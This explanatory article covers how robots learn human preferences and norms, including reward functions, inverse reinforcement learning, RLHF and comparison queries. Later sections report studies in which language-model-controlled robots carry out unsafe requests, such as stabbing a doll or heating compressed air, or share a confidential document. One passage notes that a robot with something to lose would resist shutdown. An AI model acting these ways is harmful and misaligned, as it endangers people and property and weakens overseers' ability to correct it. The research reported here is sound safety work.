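# Teaching robots human values through interaction

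## What it means to teach a robot what people want

Robots can learn from people both how to do a task and how those people would like it done. A person (the teacher) shows the robot (the learner) a movement, pushes its arm aside, compares two of its attempts or tells it what went wrong, and the robot changes its behaviour in response. Research on this kind of teaching began in robotics and now overlaps with work on *value alignment*, which means making a robot's goals match what the people it serves want, including preferences they did not state.

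Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The goal is to bring the coffee to the person waiting for it. That person may also like the arm to carry the cup low over the table, which is a personal preference; someone else might like it higher, and neither would be wrong. Keeping the cup away from the laptop is a norm, because one should not endanger other people's things, whether or not the owner is there to object. Not dropping the cup is a skill the arm needs whatever anyone prefers.

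A robot arm can learn some of what a person wants and miss the rest. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine an arm that has learned to keep a cup upright but still passes uncomfortably close to a laptop, because its teacher was concentrating on the cup. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use a coffee mug to distinguish two reasons a person might push a robot. Both kinds of push reach the robot's joints as forces, but the person may be correcting an error, such as tilting the mug so that coffee will spill, or a way of doing the task that they dislike, such as carrying the mug too high above the table.

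Norms are also difficult to teach because teachers seldom state them. Scheutz's *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* gives two examples: a machine told to build a fence must not dismantle the neighbour's fence for materials, and a Thanksgiving turkey should be dead before the machine starts cooking it. People leave such conditions out because a human pupil would already know them.

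### Values, and preferences about motion

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a widely used definition of value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016): a robot should align its values with those of the humans around it, so that its actions help maximise value for them. They modelled this as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. Researchers have still not agreed on what the term means. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions, where papers gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". They define value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and machines express abstract values, apply them in different settings and deal with conflicts between groups.

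McKinlay and colleagues define values as guiding factors in human decisions that are shared across cultures. By that standard, the height of a coffee cup is not a value. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (Gombolay, 2024) instead distinguishes aligning behaviour from aligning values. Aligning behaviour means producing the actions a person would want, given what the robot observes. Aligning values means inferring the outcomes the person is after. An arm that copies a careful route around a laptop has aligned behaviour. If someone then puts a phone on the table, the copied route is of little use, and the arm needs some understanding of the detour's purpose.

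Judging by the tasks researchers pick, most experiments teach robots preferences about motion. *Text2Interaction* (2024) distinguishes preferences about the task (what the robot should do), about motion (which path it should take) and about control (how fast, soft or precise it should be). In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), for example, participants ranked the ways a robot arm could hand them an object. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) covers several methods that adjust a robot's behaviour to people's preferences between whole movements. People do have these preferences, and researchers can measure them in a laboratory, but a study of this kind can succeed completely and still teach the robot only which paths one person prefers.

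The boundary between norms and facts about motion is blurry. A robot's distance from a laptop is a fact about motion, but it is also a norm because there is a reason for keeping that distance. The robot receives only the distance, without the reason.

### The notation

Researchers have to express these ideas as numbers before they can compute with them. The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment; Losey and colleagues use the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. An *action* is what the robot does next, which they represent as a set of torques at those joints. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action from what it senses. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the arm passes through as the policy runs.

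A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory. For a simulated version of the coffee scene, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four relevant features: the gripper's horizontal distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its horizontal distance from a person, and how close the gripper's vertical axis is to pointing straight up, which measures whether the cup is upright. The scene also includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors that the robot should ignore. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe an earlier cup-and-laptop task with about 95 yes-or-no features, some of which distinguish electronic objects from other objects. The choice of features affects what the robot can carry over to a new table, since a rule about electronic objects also protects the phone, unlike a rule about this laptop.

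A *reward function* scores trajectories. In most of these studies it is a weighted sum:

R = θ · Φ

Φ (capital phi) is the list of feature values, each summed over all the states of the trajectory. θ (theta) is the list of *reward weights*, one for each feature, which express how much each feature matters to the person and are negative where the person wants less of it. The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding up the results, and R is the total.

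Suppose a low detour scores 6 for distance from the laptop, 2 for height and 9 for uprightness, while a short, high route scores 3, 5 and 9. For a person with weights 1, −0.5 and 2, the detour totals 6 − 1 + 18 = 23 and the short route 3 − 2.5 + 18 = 18.5. Someone who likes the cup high and does not care about the laptop might have weights 0, 0.5 and 2, and would prefer the short route, 20.5 to 19. Both routes keep the cup equally upright, so the robot learns nothing about the uprightness weight from a choice between them.

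The sum puts skill, preference and norm into a single list without marking which is which. It also lets a gain on any feature offset a loss on any other. With suitable weights, the arm may go a little nearer the laptop if it can then carry the cup a little lower. That trade-off is reasonable between two preferences, but a norm about other people's property usually can't be traded away like this. Gombolay describes value alignment as inferring a *constrained* optimisation, which can include limits that no amount of reward overrides. A plain weighted sum has no such limits. The goal is often missing from the list. Losey and colleagues plan each trajectory from a given start to a given end point, so the robot learns only how to get there.

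### From what people do to what they want

Only the person has θ, and few people could recite it. The robot has to infer it from what the person does, and for that it needs an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. The usual choice is the *noisily rational model*, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(βR)

P(trajectory) is the probability that the person picks or performs that trajectory. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing exp(βR) by its sum over all the trajectories the person could have chosen gives the actual probability. Because exp is the exponential function, equal differences in reward produce equal ratios of probability. β (beta) is a number, zero or larger, that measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about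 θ. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. In the example above, the first person's two routes differ by 4.5 in reward, so that person would pick the detour about 71% of the time at β = 0.2 and about 99% of the time at β = 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula for a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by some set amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential one adds the fewest further assumptions (it has the greatest entropy). The larger the shortfall the person accepts, the lower β is. The paper also shows that the formula fits many kinds of teaching signal, provided one specifies what the person was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are two trajectories, while in a demonstration, where the teacher performs the task or guides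 the robot through it, they are all the trajectories the teacher could have shown.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the person's behaviour. It starts with a probability distribution over candidate weights and raises the probability of those under which that behaviour would have been likely. A wrong β distorts this inference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β does particular harm. This makes sense because a robot that takes the teacher for a near-perfect performer will treat an accidental wobble of the hand towards the laptop as intentional. β and θ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, and researchers have to restrict their size. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at one.

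### What makes the teaching interactive

A robot could learn what people want from recordings alone, without ever interacting with its teacher. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) wanted a narrower term for work in which the interaction matters. After three workshops on the subject, they proposed four minimal assumptions in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*. First, at least one robot and one human interact. Second, the robot's performance on a task improves through that interaction. Third, the human acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour. Fourth, the robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the human's input.

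Their examples are a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets an unfamiliar tool, and a wheelchair that changes how it navigates based on its user's reactions. A robot that only runs a ready-made classifier to detect people's moods does not qualify, even though it uses machine learning and talks to people. It would qualify if the classifier kept learning from how people responded to the robot's actions.

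The requirement that the robot influence the human excludes the most research. Baraka and colleagues point out that much work on learning from demonstrations is not interactive, because people supply all the demonstrations before the learning begins. If someone records ten demonstrations of a robot arm carrying coffee and an engineer later fits the weights to them, the arm has no effect on what the person chooses to show. The arm does influence the teaching if it tries the task itself and swings out over the laptop, and the person responds by pushing it away.

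The assumption about improvement concerns only performance on a given task, so a robot arm could meet it by spilling less coffee while taking no more care of the laptop than before. Under this definition, interactive teaching is a method that can be used to teach skills as well as values.

### The language-model version

The best-known relative of this work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. They usually fit it with the noisily rational model with two options and β set to 1, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is exp(R(A))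 / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))). Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model has to learn from the text which features separate good answers from bad ones, because nobody lists them by hand. The raters are usually not the eventual users, but their judgements go into one reward model that shapes the chatbot for everyone.

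### From copying movements to inferring rewards

The idea of robots learning from people is older than this. Baraka and colleagues trace it to *programming by demonstration*, in which a person performs the task instead of writing code for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes most of the early methods as copying the teacher by learning a direct mapping from states to actions. One exception, from 1997, rewarded a robot arm for staying close to the path its teacher had shown. Abbeel and Ng objected that this cannot work for highway driving, where the traffic is different every time. The same problem would arise on the coffee table if somebody moved the laptop.

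The alternative was to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Control theorists had worked on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour since the 1960s, and Ng and Russell brought the problem into artificial intelligence with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour. Ng and Russell ran into its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every trajectory equally good. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

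Abbeel and Ng showed how to nearly match an expert's performance without resolving the ambiguity about the expert's reward. They wrote that good driving trades off features such as following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive, they did not trust themselves to specify the weights. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is tiny. At that point, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same average feature totals as the expert. Because the reward is a weighted sum of those totals, the mixture also does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are.

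Abbeel and Ng note that the guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds the true weights. This is useful for teaching a skill but less so for teaching a value, because the guarantee covers only the setting in which the expert gave the demonstrations. A robot arm whose totals match the expert's but whose weights are wrong will do well on the teacher's table but may do badly on another.

The exponential formula for trajectories comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce a demonstrator's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals, which gives exactly the noisily rational form, with β absorbed into the weights. They tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more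 than 100,000 miles, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips not used for training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, while one rival learning method reached 75.3% and another reached 77.7% at best.

The model learned from recordings of the drivers' ordinary work, so its learning was not interactive by Baraka and colleagues' standard. The simulated coffee arm in *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same weighted sum and the same exponential model of demonstrations, but after ten demonstrations it starts choosing which pairs of trajectories to show the person next.

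## What changes when the learner has a body

Chatbot companies use RLHF in a loop. They produce candidate answers, judge them, update the model, deploy it, and go back to an earlier version if it turns out badly. Roboticists have borrowed this loop, but every step is different with a physical robot.

### The training loop, step by step

A language model can write thousands of candidate answers in parallel, and its developers can delete the ones nobody prefers. A robot arm, however, makes one movement at a time, and if it moves an object such as a cup, someone has to put the object back before the next attempt.

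Suppose, as an illustration, that the coffee arm's teacher makes 1,000 comparisons, each between two new 15-second runs. Those 2,000 runs take 8.3 hours. If returning the arm, refilling the cup and wiping the table takes 30 seconds per run, resetting adds 16.7 hours. The total is 25 hours, three times as long as the motion itself, not counting the time the teacher spends thinking. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on physical robots, a session on a cable-routing task also lasted about three times as long as the recorded motion.

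The teacher could save time by using each run in more than one comparison. The arm could make 46 runs in about 35 minutes, including resets, and those runs give 1,035 different pairs. But the robot would learn much less from these pairs than from 1,000 pairs of new runs. A perfectly consistent teacher needs only about 200 well-chosen comparisons to rank 46 runs, so any further answers would only help to average out the teacher's mistakes. The 46 runs may also miss situations the robot will face later, such as a phone left in a spot that none of them passes near.

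Some of the candidate movements also have to be bad, because a teacher can't mark a route over the laptop as the worse one unless a real or simulated arm takes it. A chatbot's terrible draft does little damage if only a rater reads it, but a real arm's terrible attempt may spill coffee on the keyboard. Using an empty cup avoids this but is less realistic, because a jerky movement no longer spills anything.

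Many researchers therefore work without people or without robots. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on learning from preferences in robotics replaces the human teacher with a ready-made reward function because of the cost. Studies with real people are small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 comparisons between animations of a simulated robot opening a window. They also saw each animation's total reward, so their answers were not entirely independent. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people's feedback trained a robot and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robot. Half of them were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

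Robot movements are also harder to judge than chatbot answers. A rater can reread two chatbot answers side by side, but a person teaching a robot arm has to watch one movement after the other and remember the first, or watch both on video, which doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezes or how it feels to sit next to the arm. Researchers seldom ask how it feels. Of the 20 studies, one measured trust and one measured how safe people felt.

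Updating the model makes the old candidates less useful, since reinforcement learning needs fresh outputs from the updated model. A chatbot needs computing time to produce these, while the arm needs more hours at the table unless engineers run the updates in a simulator, which may not match the real table. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that unsafe exploration by a robot differs in kind from generating bad text because it has physical consequences. The teacher also changes during training. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the person responds to the robot while the robot adapts to the person. Someone who has seen the arm skim past the laptop may start objecting earlier, and the robot could mistake this loss of trust for a new preference about distance.

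A deployed chatbot's answer usually changes something off the screen only after a person reads it and decides to follow it. A robot arm's output is a set of joint torques, which move a cup as soon as the motors receive them. The difference is one of degree, because companies also let language models send messages and change files on their own.

The last step is undoing mistakes. Engineers can restore a robot's old policy just as they can restore a chatbot's, but this doesn't undo the damage the robot has already done. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025) defines how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Putting a cup of coffee down in the wrong place takes a few seconds to fix, spilling it on a laptop requires a repair, and scalding somebody with it may leave a permanent scar. Text can also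 do irreversible harm, for example by leaking a password, but a robot can do it by getting an ordinary movement slightly wrong.

Even restoring the policy may be slow. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of physical AI, note that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection to every robot would be quicker but would create security and privacy risks.

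### Harm lies in the situation

The same robot movement can be safe or harmful depending on what is around the robot. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle, where the tilt, flow and path of the water can be identical whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He contrasts this with chatbots, whose safety he calls absolute because a model shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe. That is too strong, since advice about a drug dose can be right for one person and dangerous for another. But a rater can often spot a harmful answer by reading the conversation, while no one could identify a harmful movement from the motor torques alone.

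In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this difference. They tested vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each dangerous task had a safe twin that needed the same kind of movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of on a stove. The researchers trained four models on safe tasks only and compared early and late versions of each. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. One model, π0, went from 0 to 24% success on the safe version of a pouring task and from 0 to 18% on the unsafe version, which involved electronics. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. The models had learned a skill, but their training hadn't covered when not to use it, so the results don't mean that they preferred danger.

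A reward function can penalise the spill only if one of its features depends on the laptop. Even with that feature, three much harder problems remain.

Many norms about handling objects have never been written down. People write a great deal about what not to say, and chatbot companies add more rules, but few texts explain that you shouldn't carry a full cup over somebody's keyboard or rest a hot pan on a book. Large models pick up some of these norms from text and pictures, but nobody has a complete list, so nobody can check which ones a model has missed. Comparing two robot runs helps only when one of them happens to break the norm.

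Even when a norm is written down, a robot can follow it only as well as it perceives its surroundings. It can't apply "Keep liquids away from electronics" to a closed laptop under a newspaper, or to one that the cup hides from the camera. Developers can search a chatbot's answers for forbidden content, but the harm in a robot's movement depends on where everything in the room is, which the robot can only estimate. Better cameras and object recognition would improve that estimate, so this looks more like a hard engineering problem than a puzzle about values.

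The remaining gap concerns acts that are right or wrong because of their purpose, or because of what would otherwise have happened. Chest compressions can break ribs, but they are still right when someone's heart has stopped, because that person will die without them. They would be an assault on someone who is well. Two trajectories with the same feature values get the same reward, whatever the weights. To distinguish the two cases, a designer would have to add features for the purpose of the act, the person's consent and a prediction of what would happen if the robot did nothing.

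A robot could learn some of this through perception, by checking for a pulse and predicting the result of waiting. Consent and purpose are harder to perceive. The patient may have refused resuscitation years ago, in a document that is now in a drawer. Current models don't appear to take purpose into account. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) found that in one simulated kitchen, a robot model completed tasks about as often for harmful stated reasons as for harmless ones. It also found that safety filters designed for chat missed most reasons that only implied harm.

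### Why stopping is not always safe

A chatbot that is unsure can decline to answer. This can be unhelpful, or harmful in an emergency, but it doesn't directly cause a physical accident. A robot that stops still takes up space and is often holding something, so stopping can itself cause an accident. If the coffee arm opens its gripper above the laptop, it drops the cup. A drone that cuts its motors falls. The robot also can't always wait for a person to review the case, because a tipping cup can spill before anyone responds.

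In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test policies that other methods had trained not to perform a certain task, such as turning on a stove. Some of these policies left the stove alone when they controlled the robot from the beginning. But when the researchers let the original policy begin the task and handed control to the retrained one partway through, those same policies turned the stove on every time. They had learned not to start the task but had not learned to stop partway through. In another task, some of the policies left the job unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. A test that only checked whether the robot had completed the forbidden task would have counted the dropped bottle as a success.

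To fix this, the researchers taught stopping as a skill. They took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced the action at every moment with "keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is". They trained the policy on these altered demonstrations together with normal demonstrations of the permitted tasks. The original policy finished the forbidden tasks in 99.7% of the takeovers, while the retrained one finished them in 1.3% and didn't drop anything. When the researchers left out the normal demonstrations on two groups of tasks, the robot could no longer do any of the permitted tasks.

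Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which they had checked beforehand that holding still was a good response. Holding still is fine for an arm with a bottle, but an arm whose coffee is already dripping onto the keyboard should move away first. The safe response depends on the state, as the harm does, so a teacher who wants a robot to stop properly has to show it how to stop at different points in the task.

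A robot can cause an accident while trying to be cautious. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a small wheeled robot in an office. One model tried to warn the researchers about some stairs, but drove off the edge when it moved closer to take a photograph. The model seems to have meant well, so far as a model can, but it steered badly.

### Do safeguards trained for chat carry over?

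Companies have spent years training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the same models now control some robots. In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that the models don't reliably refuse such requests when they control robots, and that people can trick these robots into unsafe acts. They think this is because chat training mostly teaches a model to recognise bad requests, whereas a robot has to notice when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. They recommend several layers of protection, which GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises as written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes information about safety.

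In an often-cited example from a stress test, researchers asked the office robot for a picture of an open laptop that showed a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent one. GPT-5 declined to read out or share what was on the screen, but it told the person exactly where to find the laptop. The example doesn't establish that a model which protects confidential information in text will reveal it once it has a camera. Claude may have misread the screen. Sharrock and colleagues say it may not have understood that the document was confidential, and in the published exchange it described the screen as an email inbox. Both models have also since been replaced by their makers.

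Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, because they kept the models and tasks the same and changed only what the models controlled. They gave seven leading models five unsafe requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in water. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models received camera images and moved a simulated robot's grippers, they refused 19% of the time. On a real two-armed robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 such trials. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every text request but refused none on the real robot.

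To test whether the models complied because they couldn't tell what the objects were, Sun and colleagues gave them a list of the objects. When told in text that they controlled a robot and asked for a plan, the models refused the burner request in 51 of 70 samples and the power bank request in 68 of 70. With the same list and actual control of the simulated robot, they never refused either request. So unwritten norms, the first of the three gaps, can't be the main problem here, because the models could state the norm when asked but did not apply it when acting.

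In the transcripts from the real robot, the researchers found that the most common problem was misidentified objects. Two models, for example, described a baby doll as a white bag-like object. In other runs, a model named the object correctly but failed to think through what would happen to it. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol was told to stab the doll, recognised it, and stabbed it anyway. Better vision would help only with the first of these problems.

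Two Claude models agreed to every user's request to stab the doll in text, but that task drew more refusals than any other once models controlled the robot. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so it isn't clear that refusing was right. Each task had only one wording, a language model labelled the simulated trials, and the exact percentages could easily change with other tasks. But the drop from 73% to 19% was repeated on real hardware and is too large for these details to explain.

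RLHF is a plausible reason for the drop, though the experiment doesn't test it. If raters compared only text, no part of the reward directly ranks one arm movement below another, so the model has to generalize from text to movement, which it sometimes does.

### What a body makes easier

A body also has advantages for teachers and engineers, such as richer feedback. A single comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A push on the robot's arm has a direction, a strength and a timing, and robots can learn from all three.

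Coroiu and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether it matters when people give a robot feedback. Forty-four people sorted crates beside a robot and rated, with a thumbs up or down, whether it kept enough distance from others. One group could give a rating whenever they liked, while the other got a prompt after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. People in the prompted group gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive, compared with about five each, 78% of them positive, in the other group. But the freely timed ratings matched much better with how safe people later said they had felt, apparently because people spoke up when something bothered them.

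The experiment has weaknesses that favour this result. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood, and the robot always stopped before a collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". Timing is also not unique to robots, since a chatbot user can press a thumbs-down button at any moment. Force is closer to being unique to robots, but it is ambiguous, because a person who bumps into the arm while reaching for a biscuit also pushes it.

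Limits on force and speed are a stronger advantage, because they hold whatever the model outputs. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. The international standard ISO 10218-2 requires robots that work alongside people to have features such as power and force limiting. Barez would go further, adding zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the AI being right. Chatbots have no comparable safeguards, and slowing their output doesn't make dangerous instructions any safer.

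These limits work well against collisions but poorly against most of the harms in this section. An arm can stay within them and still pour coffee into a laptop. Alt and colleagues make the same criticism of existing safety standards, which cover immediate harm from impact but would not stop a robot from handing a knife to a toddler. A zone around a person also works only if a sensor detects the person, and whether an emergency brake is safe depends on what the robot is holding. A strict force limit would also rule out helpful actions such as chest compressions. A speed limit is still worth having on the coffee arm because it protects the person from the arm, but a teacher still has to teach the arm to protect the laptop.

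Christov-Moore and colleagues make the boldest claim, that having a body could make a machine care about others. They reason that a physical agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage it, sometimes permanently. To last, it has to keep itself working, and they argue that the best way to do that over a long time is to keep many future options open. Other agents affect those options, so if it depends on them, it has a reason to keep them safe and able to act. It may even come to treat reliable partners as an extension of itself, since on this account the self includes whatever an agent can dependably control.

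This is a theory, with a sketch of how to study it using reinforcement learning but no experiment. The step from self-preservation to care is weak because it works only as long as the agent needs the others. A robot that could manage without people, or gain by competing with them, would lose its reason to look after them. Today's robot arms don't meet the starting conditions either, because they have nothing to lose. If the coffee arm breaks, someone buys a new gripper and copies the old policy onto it. Engineers could build a robot that has something to lose, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off, which would make it harder to correct. Even if it did come to care whether its owner stays safe and capable, it would still have to learn from that person how high to carry the cup.

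## Choosing how the person will teach

A person can teach a robot arm to carry coffee around a laptop by guiding the arm along a good route, picking the better of two routes, saying "good" or "bad" while the arm moves, or telling it to stay clear of the laptop. Baraka and colleagues sort most teaching signals into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. They treat natural language separately because one sentence can do the job of several of these. Leaving aside corrections, such as a push on the moving arm, the signals differ in how much information they give the robot, how much work they require from the teacher, and how the robot misbehaves when the teaching fails.

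### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows the robot a route, a speed and a destination at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated path past a rug. When a person chose between two paths that both reached the goal, the choice could show that they wanted to avoid the rug, but it revealed nothing about the goal. A single demonstration revealed both preferences, because the person could have shown a path that crossed the rug or stopped short of the goal.

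A teacher can demonstrate a task by hand guiding (also called kinesthetic teaching), by remote control or on video. In hand guiding, the teacher holds the robot's arm and moves it while the robot records its joint positions. In remote control, the teacher steers the robot with a joystick, a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. In a video demonstration, the teacher performs the task, such as carrying a cup, and the robot learns from the video.

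Video is the easiest of these methods for the teacher, but it is the hardest for the robot to learn from because human and robot bodies move differently. A hand can wrap around a mug, while a two-fingered gripper may have to take it by the rim. A robot's elbow may swing out sideways where a person's would hang down. The video shows where the mug went, but not which torques would move the robot's arm along the same path, and the arm may be unable to follow that path at all. Hand guiding and remote control avoid this problem because the robot's own body makes the movement. Chatbots don't have this problem either, since a person who writes an example answer produces text, just as the chatbot does.

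Learning a reward function removes part of the difficulty. If the features describe the cup's path rather than the joints, the robot can score a path that a human hand took and then plan its own way to score well. But to infer the weights, it also has to know which other paths the teacher could have taken. Someone reaching across the table may lift the cup high only to keep their forearm clear of the laptop's screen. If the robot compares this path with the paths its own arm could have taken, it may conclude that the person likes the cup high.

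Hand guiding can also mislead the robot because the teacher has to stand next to the arm, so every demonstration brings the cup close to a person. If distance from people is one of the features, the robot may infer that people don't mind having hot coffee near them.

Remote control lets the teacher keep a distance from the robot, but it is hard to do well. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch robot to move its seven-jointed arm to a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Participants steered the gripper from a keyboard, and many struggled. One wrote that the method was difficult for someone who isn't "kinetically gifted".

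The participants trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. The researchers found that in several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test scene, the block stood closer to the robot than it had during training, so the robot would have lost more reward by going near the block than it would have gained by reaching the goal. A coffee arm with the same fault would look careful on the teacher's table, but might not deliver the coffee once someone moved the laptop closer.

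Even a skilful demonstration can be poor evidence of what a person wants from a robot, because people don't always want a robot to behave as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study which suggested that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

Demonstrations are the best choice when the robot doesn't yet know what the task is and the teacher can perform it reasonably well. They can also help when nobody has given the robot a list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, start with the path the teacher showed and generate altered versions of it. They then train several neural networks to score the teacher's path above the altered ones. In their user study, participants preferred this method to the alternatives, and the robot's movements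 matched the intended tasks better. The method assumes that nearby paths are worse than the teacher's. If the teacher's hand shakes and an altered path happens to be steadier, the robot still learns to score the shaky path higher.

### Comparisons

People can compare two movements without any skill at controlling the robot. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) recommends comparisons for tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as moving an arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and notes that people also find it hard to give a movement a numerical score.

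Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its teacher and gives each a probability of 50%. If the teacher cares mostly about the laptop, a wide detour scores 2 points more than the direct route. If the teacher is mostly in a hurry, the detour scores 1 point less. With β set to 1, the noisily rational model gives the probability that the teacher picks the detour:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D is the detour's score minus the direct route's score. The probability that the teacher chooses the detour is 0.88 for a teacher who cares about the laptop (D = 2) and 0.27 for one in a hurry (D = −1).

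The teacher picks the detour. The robot multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the laptop and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for the hurry. It then divides each result by their sum, 0.575, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The laptop hypothesis now has a probability of 77%. If the teacher picks the detour again from a new pair of routes with the same score differences, that rises to 91%. If the teacher had picked the direct route the first time, the probability would have fallen to 14%. Real systems do the same calculation with many candidate sets of weights instead of two hypotheses.

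#### Picking the next question

Because a comparison gives the robot so little information, the pairs should be chosen carefully. Sadigh and colleagues' robot constructs each pair from two physically possible movements. It looks for the pair whose answer will remove the most *volume* from its set of hypotheses, meaning the total probability lost when the robot multiplies, before it rescales. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that the robot scores each pair by the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove, because it can't know which answer it will get.

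In the coffee example, the answer "detour" removes 0.425 of the probability and "direct" removes 0.575. The question's score is the smaller of the two, 0.425. In a driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new ones.

However, the rule has a serious flaw. It can score a pointless question above a useful one. Suppose the robot shows the same route twice. Under both hypotheses, the teacher picks either copy with a probability of 50%, so either answer removes a volume of 0.5, more than the 0.425 for the useful question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that for a closely related version of the rule, which averages over the possible answers, a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. Nearly identical options also score well, so a robot might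 ask whether to pass 24.9 or 25.1 centimetres from the laptop, which no teacher could answer with confidence.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with *information gain*:

information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (teacher's expected uncertainty about the answer)

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. The best question is easy for the teacher to answer, but the robot can't predict the answer. In the coffee example, the robot's uncertainty is 0.98 bits and the teacher's averages 0.68, so the answer gives the robot 0.30 bits of information on average. When the two routes are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the answer gives the robot no information.

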